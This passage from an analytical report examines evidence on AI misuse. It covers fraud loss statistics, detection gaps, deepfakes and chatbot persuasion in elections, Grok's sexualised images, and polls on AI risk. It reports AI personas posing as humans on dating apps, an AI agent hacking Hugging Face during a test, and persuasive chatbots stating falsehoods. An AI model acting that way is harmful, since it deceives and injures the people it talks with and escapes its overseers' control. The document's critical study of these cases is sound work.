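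Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion in losses in four years would require growth of about 34% a year. The FBI's total grew by 33% in 2024, to $16.6 billion. That nearly matches the forecast, but it doesn't show that AI caused the growth. The FBI's list of crime types for 2024 had no category for AI. Recorded losses had also risen by nearly half in 2022, from $6.9 billion to $10.3 billion, though OpenAI released ChatGPT only a month before that year ended.

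Adding an AI category to complaint forms would help only if victims knew when they were dealing with AI. Anthropic's September report describes a company in China that used Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, while the company advertised the apps as fully human. It hired real people for video calls so users who became suspicious would see a live face. Someone who lost money there might complain about a dishonest dating app without mentioning AI.

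Anthropic counted the personas' messages, about 2.36 million, but gave no figure for how much money users had lost. The victims know how much they lost but not that AI was involved. Estimating the cost of AI fraud would require combining data on AI use with data on victims' losses, and no public statistic does this.

### Why the counts can be wrong in both directions

The number of reported cases depends on more than the amount of misuse. Let *M* be the true number of cases, *d* the share that someone detects, recognises as involving AI and reports, and *F* the number of cases that someone wrongly counts:

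reported cases = *M* × *d* + *F*

Suppose there are 1,000 real cases of misuse, 5% of them are detected, and 50 other cases are counted by mistake. The reported total is 100. If companies get twice as good at detection, the total rises to 150 with no increase in misuse. If misuse doubles while criminals move to places where they are half as likely to be noticed, the total stays at 100 and the problem looks stable.

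Both errors happen in practice. *F* made up most of NCMEC's AI-related total for 2025, and it may have made up most of the 2,272 "AI-driven" ransomware attacks. *d* is probably low for many kinds of misuse, because an AI company sees only its own users. The service that gave the chikungunya researchers access to Claude began using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not follow those requests. A developer of military software in China, also described in the September report, used Claude alongside another model that ran on a private network. People who use only open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with any company.

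Companies can also miss what happens on their own systems. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack on Hugging Face until well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. OpenAI was running that agent itself as part of a test, so a customer trying to avoid attention should be harder to spot. Even known incidents can take months to become public. The Medicare breach happened in June 2026, but the Australian government revealed it only in September, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government.

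Published cases of AI misuse aren't a random sample. Anthropic chose "the most notable and novel" ones for its September report, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such misuse is or how skilled the typical offender is. Careful attackers are less likely to appear. Anthropic notes that people who openly state a harmful purpose tend to be unsophisticated, while more capable ones make their requests look legitimate. The published cases also leave out people who try to misuse a model, get nothing useful and give up. They may therefore understate what the best attackers do with AI and overstate how much it helps everyone else.

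How much these gaps matter depends on the claim. An attack that killed thousands of people would be noticed, even if investigators never learned whether AI had helped. The lack of any known AI-assisted biological catastrophe is therefore strong evidence that none has happened. The lack of reports is much weaker evidence that nobody is trying, because most failed attempts would leave no victims to report them.

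Some of the problems have fairly simple remedies. A company could publish how many accounts it searched and how many it found misusing its models, in addition to its most striking cases. Anthropic partly did this for its 30-day search, reporting how many research projects it found but not how many accounts it examined. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it was redesigning its reporting system to allow more detail about AI, but that companies would still decide how much to fill in. It added that Amazon's reports had not even included the files in question.

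## Elections, persuasion and fake images

Nearly half of the world's people could vote in the national elections of 2023 and 2024, the first since chatbots and image generators became widely available. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) quotes forecasts of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and of elections getting "screwed up". The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation first in its 2024 list of the most severe global risks over the next two years, and linked the change from the previous year's list to generative AI.

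The ranking came from a survey of 1,490 experts in universities, business, government and civil society, according to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*. It shows what these experts feared, but unlike the biology forecasts, it gave no figures, such as a number of fakes or changed votes, that anyone could check afterwards. It also covered falsehoods of every kind, including lies politicians tell in speeches without using AI, so a bad year for misinformation would not by itself have shown that the fears about AI were justified.

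### What observers counted

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, followed several of the elections as they happened. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that the institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the UK general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. An earlier count by the institute found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed.

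Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), a law firm's summary of the institute's later research, quotes the institute as finding "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes of viral AI disinformation in the US presidential election. The institute also traced how three of the best-known fakes had spread, and found that people did most of the spreading. A parody video of Kamala Harris reached its peak after Elon Musk shared it. Another video falsely showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to kill Donald Trump. Of the ten accounts that did most to spread it, four belonged to news providers or fact-checkers who were reporting that it was fake.

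In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor, who had led the work on marginal risk described earlier, and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in *Wired* magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found that half were not meant to deceive. These included parodies and campaign material that openly used AI, such as the cloned voice of a Californian candidate who had laryngitis. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that producing similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

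The most famous case was a robocall in January 2024 that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. Judging by these 39 cases, the marginal risk from AI fakes in 2024 was low. But in that estimate, each fake is considered separately. Someone who wanted 10,000 different recordings, each naming a voter's street and polling station, would save a great deal by using AI, and the 2024 cases can't show what would happen if somebody tried.

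Two other counts measured AI's share of known misinformation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around that year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, collected about 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US election. Around 6% involved generative AI, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election* (2024). "Cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing such as slowing a video down or cutting out a word, were seven times as common. These shares depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine, and an AI fake that nobody recognised would count as ordinary misinformation or not at all.

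### Why a count of fakes doesn't measure votes

The totals vary a lot with the method. DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, searched 46,022 news articles and found 146 AI-related incidents in the US election alone, nearly twice as many as the *Wired* database had for the whole world. A list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, but it starts in September 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their total could be low because fakes were rare or because the database missed many. Fakes sent through private messages are especially easy to miss.

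Even a perfect count of fakes would be a poor measure of their effect on votes, because some fakes reach far more people than others. For example, if every fake changes the vote of one viewer in 1,000, a single fake seen by five million people changes 5,000 votes, while a hundred fakes seen by 1,000 people each change 100 votes in total. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare people who saw a fake with similar people who didn't, and none of these counts did that. Voters' own reports are also unreliable, because people are poor judges of why they vote as they do. In one survey that Gilbert + Tobin cite, 48% of Americans felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice, but many would have made the same choice without them.

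In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the UK Parliament in January 2025 that the institute's researchers had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI content meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell gave two reasons to think the effect was small: there was much less AI content than ordinary falsehood, and the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. News reports presented this as a finding of no meaningful effect. IET wrote that AI fakes "did not meaningfully impact election results", and VICE wrote that they "Didn't Sway the 2024 Election". Both statements may well be true, but the researchers had not shown either one.

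Older research on campaigns provides better support for the reassuring view. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. If well-funded professional campaigns struggle to change votes, a few dozen fakes probably didn't change many.

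Some harm came from the fear of fakes. Stockwell describes a British candidate whose profile picture looked AI-edited. A rumour spread that the candidate did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse. In the United States, some people claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the race was a deepfake, citing his skin colour. Exaggerated warnings may have made such mistakes more likely, though nobody has measured by how much.

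The forecasts of an AI catastrophe in 2024 were too strong. Many false stories spread that year, but the largest didn't depend on AI. Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven either of two major false stories from the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about hurricane relief.

### What a conversation can do

The fakes of 2024 were mostly images, recordings and videos that people looked at and scrolled past. Two large studies published in December 2025 instead tested chatbots that argue with a person and answer objections.

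*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, their ratings shifted by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions tested. The researchers estimated a shift of 15.9 points for a combination of model, training and instructions chosen to be as persuasive as possible, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

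These are points on a scale of agreement, so a shift of ten points does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people may have moved a lot.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025, in *Nature*) tested chatbot persuasion about actual candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump. Their preference moved two to three points out of 100 towards the bot's candidate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

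Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, people who talked with the pro-Harris bot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who talked with the pro-Trump bot. In Canada, the corresponding differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. Each of these figures compares two groups that bots had pushed in opposite directions, so the effect of one bot compared with no conversation would be smaller. Support for Harris rose by 2.1 points between the start and end of the pro-Harris conversations. Participants stated their intentions minutes after the conversation, and these may not match how they actually voted.

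Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point and suggest that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". This fairly describes the effect on someone who has a conversation with an AI, but it's less fair as a comparison of campaign methods, because an advertisement takes only seconds of attention and can reach millions of people who never chose to see it.

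### Persuasive and less accurate

Both studies found that the bots persuaded mainly by supplying information. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to give facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeals to moral values. When Lin and colleagues told a pro-Poilievre bot to avoid facts, it gained him 2.5 points instead of 7.2.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. Of the claims Hackenburg and colleagues checked, 81% were rated accurate. When they told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but about 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. In the combination designed for maximum persuasion, nearly 30% of claims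 were inaccurate.

The bots' false claims do not seem to be what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who co-wrote both papers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The bots probably make false claims because a model told to produce fact after fact runs out of good ones. Lin and colleagues also found that bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every bot to stick to the truth.

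Giving the models personal information made them only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, which lends little support to the long-held worry among campaigners and journalists that AI would study each voter and tailor its message to that person's weaknesses. The evidence better supports the fear that leading companies' safeguards won't stop people from making persuasive bots. Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, and this raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about six points to nine, level with a version of GPT-4o. Someone who wants a persuasive bot therefore doesn't need a leading company's model.

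*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also raised more money for Save the Children than canvassers whose firm had been fundraising for the charity for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked with AI gave about 15 pence more.

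The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. All the exchanges were in writing, so a good canvasser talking to voters in person might do better than these results suggest.

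Simon and Altay wrote in 2025 that AI models were not necessarily more effective than the best existing messages. For text conversations with strangers, that now looks too cautious. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that it would remain "extremely hard" to convince people of false information that they disagree with, with or without AI. The experiments weaken this claim but don't refute it, because they measured opinions, not belief in particular falsehoods. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of humans.

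### Finding voters and holding their attention

AI fakes had no visible effect on the 2024 elections, but conversations with AI do change minds in experiments. Both can be true because the experiments skip the hardest part of a campaign, which is to find voters, get them to reply to a machine, and keep them reading despite the other distractions on their phones. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants in the US experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

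The effect also fades.

| Experiment | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, GPT-4o | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Five to ten months | 14% |

In the last of these, the shift fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The remaining effect is small but surprisingly durable for a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

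A rough calculation shows how much reach matters:

change in a candidate's vote share = share of voters reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 1% of voters to have a full conversation with its chatbot a month before the election, the conversation raises support among them by two percentage points, and a third of that increase lasts until election day. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by less than 0.007 percentage points, or about 330 votes in an election with five million voters. That would matter only in an extremely close race, and a rival campaign with its own bot could cancel it out. If the campaign reached half of all voters, it would gain more than 16,000 votes, which could decide many elections, but no campaign is known to have held conversations on anything like that scale.

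The reach of AI persuasion could grow. In the 2025 study, people could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, so some must have found the conversation worth having. According to the 2026 study, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to exchange messages with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company or government that quietly made such a chatbot favour one side would already have an audience. But Simon and Altay cite a survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for political news and information.

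The claim that AI can change political opinions in conversation is now well supported, but whether it can swing an election remains untested. To test this, researchers would need to offer conversations with an AI to a random half of a large group of real voters, without paying them to stay, and then compare how the two halves voted. Local elections would be a good place to start. Stockwell thinks the risk is higher there because voters' opinions are less fixed and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

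### The 2026 midterms

AI-made advertising became an ordinary campaign tool in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for about nine in ten of the ads.

The dollar figure is more informative than the ratio. If $187 million is more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, the 2024 amount was less than about $63,000. By comparison, campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 presidential election, according to Simon and Altay. Almost any substantial spending would be an enormous multiple of such a small base, and the 2024 figure may also exclude ads that nobody identified as AI-made.

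The total doesn't measure deception either. Some campaigns used AI to make background footage they would once have bought from a picture library. Others made deepfakes, including a monologue that a candidate for the Senate in Texas never gave. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. That is a high rate, but a video that doesn't disclose its use of AI doesn't necessarily mislead anyone or break a law. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) explains that most state laws on political deepfakes require only that campaigns disclose the use of AI. An invented crowd scene may not count as a deepfake, so those laws may not cover it.

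These figures are strong evidence of use, but they don't measure whether the ads won votes, and a month after the election there is no good evidence either way. The persuasion experiments can't settle the question, because an ad can't hold a conversation. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Even the written message was unlike most ads, since it was 200 words long and participants were paid to read it. AI-made ads are probably about as persuasive as other ads, which is not very persuasive, and their main benefit to campaigns is probably that they are cheaper and faster to make.

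### Sexual images made without consent

Most deepfakes were sexual and showed women, even while journalists were looking for deepfakes of candidates. Deeptrace, a Dutch company that detected fake videos, found 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. *AI-pocalypse Now*, Carr and Köhler's 2024 analysis for the Munich Security Conference, still put sexual images of women at an estimated 90% of all deepfakes. Both percentages cover only the deepfakes that somebody found, so they leave out images that classmates or former partners shared privately. Neither measures the number of victims.

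Fears about elections were easier to overstate than fears about sexual fakes, partly because a fake of a politician affects an election only if voters see it, believe it and change their vote as a result. A sexual fake can harm the person in it even if everyone knows it is fake, because making and sharing the image is itself the abuse. AI also clearly adds to the risk of this abuse, which is why Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable in 2024.

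The databases of election fakes tracked political content, so they could not show the scale of non-consensual images. Kapoor and Narayanan called these images a real danger of AI but set them aside as a different problem. But that problem overlaps with election fakes. Stockwell reports that female politicians were depicted in deepfake pornography during the 2024 UK campaign, and many said it left them distressed or feeling sick. Stockwell warns that such abuse could discourage women from standing for office. If it does, deepfakes could affect elections without deceiving any voters, and counts of misleading videos would not capture that effect.

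Sexualized fake images of real people got much more attention in January 2026 because of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Users had found that they could reply to a photograph of a woman and ask Grok to put her in a bikini or undress her further, and Grok would post the result publicly. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people in this way.

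The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days, and judged about 65% of the sample to be sexualised. From this it estimated that Grok had made roughly three million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

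With a sample that large, the main total has a sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The figure for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 images in the sample and on guesses about age. The group's definition of "sexualised" is a larger source of uncertainty. It included people in underwear or swimwear, so it covered pictures that many viewers would not call sexual. *The New York Times* put the number of sexualised images of women over nine days at 1.8 million.

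Neither number is a count of victims. A picture alone doesn't show whether the person in it is real, whether she agreed, or whether she was already wearing a bikini in the original photograph. One woman may also appear in hundreds of pictures. The claim that Grok made "three million non-consensual deepfakes" therefore goes beyond the evidence. There is still good evidence of harm. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for non-consensual intimate images as well documented, although there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is. Even if only one in 100 of the three million images showed a real person who had not agreed to it, Grok would have produced 30,000 abusive images in 11 days.

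## What the public believes and why claims drift from the evidence

Most Americans are worried about AI, and more worry about people misusing it than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 52% of adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. It also reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned about future AI systems threatening human survival.

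*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was developing too fast.

Small changes in wording can change poll results a lot, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones, though wording did affect the results. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% chose it and only 9% gave a positive one. All five polls used random samples. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans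 under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

### Worry is not an estimate

These answers describe how concerned people are, so they can't be right or wrong in the way a forecast can. Someone who puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 1% has good reason to be very concerned, and someone who puts it at 20% may say they are "somewhat" concerned. The 73% figure is therefore compatible with almost any average estimate of the risk and can't show that the public is miscalibrated.

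Even careful writers sometimes treat worry as belief. Roser restates Quinnipiac's finding about concern as 73% of Americans who "believe there is a risk" that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The share who believe there is some risk could be higher, because a person can believe a small risk exists without being concerned about it. The share who think the threat is likely could be much lower. A Quinnipiac computer scientist also concluded that Americans were "much more worried" about misuse than about AI itself, but the question asked only which of the two concerned people more, so it didn't measure how worried they were about either.

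Worry has also not grown in step with AI's abilities. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed between 50% and 52% in every survey since, up to June 2026. Between 2023 and 2026, AI went from giving attackers little measurable help to carrying out break-ins. Perhaps people saw early where the technology was heading. The steady share may also reflect Pew's wording, since respondents weigh concern against excitement and a rise in both would not show up.

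Politics seems to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's respondents are volunteers, so the levels deserve some caution, but the two groups' views diverged even though the same evidence was available to both.

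Comparing the public with specialists doesn't settle who is right either. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had presented work at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more worried about jobs, with 56% highly concerned about losses, compared with 25% of the experts.

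The gap between experts and the public mostly disappeared on the topics closest to misuse. Many people in both groups worried about impersonation and the misuse of personal data, and 70% of experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. Only about one in ten people in either group thought AI would be good for elections. So the public's fear of misuse doesn't obviously come from knowing less about AI. But people who build or study AI aren't necessarily experts on crime or weapons, and the survey dates from 2024.

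### Surveys that ask for numbers

Researchers have to ask people for numerical estimates to test whether the public overestimates AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for such estimates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the first surveys, and the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of one from May and June 2026.

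| Question | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| Share of US rideshare trips in self-driving vehicles by the end of 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 35% | 62% |

Superforecasters put the last figure at 70%, twice the public's estimate. The public therefore feels worse about AI than experts do, but expects AI to do less, including less catastrophic harm. This counts against the idea that people worry about AI because they overestimate its power.

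The public's lower forecast doesn't prove that it is underestimating the danger, since the experts' forecast may be too high. If such an event happens by 2050, the squared error will be 0.42 for the public and 0.14 for the experts. If none happens, it will be 0.12 for the public and 0.38 for the experts. The question also covers much more than misuse. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of AI as a weapon. None of these surveys asked the public for a numerical estimate about misuse alone.

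The same survey did produce an expert forecast that people can soon check. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. If AI progress is slow through 2030, the median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, the forecasts are $31 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's totals will show which forecast was closer, but not how much of the losses AI caused. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), a technical report, notes that AI's net effect on cybercrime could even be positive, and that establishing this would take more data and modelling.

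A narrower question is easier to score. On Metaculus, forecasters predicted whether language models would play an important part in a major cyberattack before 2025 (*Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs*, 2023). The final forecast was 0.4%, and the answer was no. But the question closed on the last day of 2024, when there was hardly any time left for an attack, so forecasts from the autumn of 2023 would be a fairer test.

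### Does fear of extinction hide present harms?

Some critics think the public worries about the wrong dangers. In 2023 *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editorial called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and unconstructive. The critics' claim is partly about psychology, so researchers can test it.

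*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter. The immediate harms included bias and job losses as well as misinformation, so they only partly overlap with misuse.

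Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment people also rated AI as more capable of causing those. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result, from the second experiment, gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after correction for multiple comparisons the p-value was 0.051, just short of significance. The third and largest experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction. Its published figures imply a 95% interval from about 0.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, which makes a large distraction effect unlikely. The title's "do not distract"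 is a fair reading, though slightly firmer than the text, which reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

The experiments measured immediate reactions to five headlines, so they can't show what years of coverage do or how editors and officials divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats them as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulation.

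### Who gains from a claim

A company that sells protection against cyberattacks benefits when customers feel threatened, so it has a reason to study frightening possibilities, count generously and publicise the largest number. The withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on ransomware fits this pattern, since two of its authors worked for a security company. But one paper can't show how common the problem is, and security companies don't all promote the same view. Aisle, for example, publicised results that made Claude Mythos look less special.

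Some sellers argue against alarm. David Sancho, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, wrote in Tech Monitor that known cases of AI in ransomware were "exceptions rather than proof of a broader pattern", and that AI might help attackers refine code or write convincing messages but not build complete attacks from scratch. This was a sensible reading of thin evidence, and it was more believable because it seemed to go against his employer's interest. But later evidence went against his prediction. By September 2026 Anthropic was describing an extortion operation in which AI agents did nearly all the work.

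AI companies want investors and customers to think their models are powerful, but they also want regulators and the public to think the models are safe to release. The first aim favours dramatic demonstrations, while the second favours comparisons that make a new model look harmless, such as measuring it against the previous model or a competitor's instead of against what people can already find on the internet. A company can serve both aims in one announcement by describing a frightening ability and then the safeguards that contain it. These statements may all be true. Any bias comes from which tests the company runs, which baseline it uses and which results it publishes.

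People inside the AI industry seem to see it more favourably than those outside it. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of AI experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Company staff may know more about their employers' precautions, people who trust the industry may be more willing to join it, or self-interest may influence their views. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

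Opponents of regulation benefit from playing down risk. They need to show only that nobody has proved AI dangerous, not that it is safe, so a small trial with a null result is useful to them for years. The evidence that this incentive has distorted claims about misuse is weaker than the evidence about sellers of security products. Opponents often make a different argument. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. That argument is about the drawbacks of slowing down, and someone could accept it while believing every warning about misuse.

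Campaigners for stricter rules have the opposite incentive. The group that estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced chose a broad definition, which raised the total, but it disclosed that definition.

### Are the warnings marketing?

In September 2026 the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether talk of AI threatening humanity was "a ploy to hype AI powers" before a stock market listing. She wrote in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that she didn't know and that the truth was probably somewhere in the middle. Others have made the accusation more confidently, particularly about Mythos.

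If AI companies' warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect them to cluster around product launches and fundraising, and to be vivid but hard to check. We would expect independent tests to find less than the companies announced, and the companies to avoid steps that cost them money or invite binding rules. We would also expect people with nothing to sell to be less worried than the companies are.

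Some of this fits Anthropic's warning about Mythos, which was also the announcement of a new model. The warning relied on selected successes that outsiders could barely check, and Anthropic released the model's successor about two months later.

The independent tests fit a pure marketing explanation much less well. Britain's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI, which have no model to sell, both found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in hacking ability, and later checks supported the claim of thousands of serious flaws.

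The companies' political demands don't fit that explanation easily either. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. If the warnings are meant to make the public like AI, they are failing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

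People who make the charge have replies to this. The warnings might be meant for investors and governments, who may take danger as a sign of power. Large companies may welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Keeping a model from the public might make it more desirable. Any of these could be true, but together they make the theory very hard to test. If releasing a model and withholding it are both taken to show that the warning was hype, the company's behaviour is no longer evidence either way.

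Superforecasters, who mostly have no stake in AI companies, gave a higher chance of a major AI disaster than AI experts did. This is evidence against the idea that only people with something to sell are worried, but it is weak because the superforecasters read the same warnings as everyone else and the question covered accidents as well as misuse.

Suppose the motive is real. What follows for the claim? The usual rule for updating on evidence gives an answer:

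odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. If the company would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 69%. If commercial motives would lead the company to warn 60% of the time even without a real danger, the estimate should rise only to 27%. If the company would issue the warning no matter what, the warning gives the reader no information and the estimate should stay at 20%.

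A company's motive for warning about a danger is a reason to give its word less weight and to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. The same reasoning applies to a company that says its model is safe, or to a critic who has built an audience by calling AI overhyped.

### Exaggeration that starts in the press release

Exaggeration in science news, which people often blame on journalists, can begin in the press release. A 2014 study in the *BMJ* by Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 British universities with the papers behind them and the news stories that followed. A third of the releases made stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper supported. When a release did this, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't.

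The study was observational, so it can't rule out that press officers and journalists were each tempted to exaggerate the same findings. The simplest explanation is still that reporters short of time work from the press release. Nobody seems to have done the same count for AI misuse, but the institutions behind the MIT Sloan paper and PromptLock made some of the strongest claims themselves. Distortion in press releases mostly overstates findings, because reporters have less reason to cover a release that makes a finding sound smaller.

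A claim loses more detail when one outlet summarises another. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) condenses a *Financial Times* report into a few sentences. The line under the headline keeps three words from a Google DeepMind researcher, in the claim that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A reader of the summary can't tell what information the researcher meant, or how much laboratory work would have to follow.

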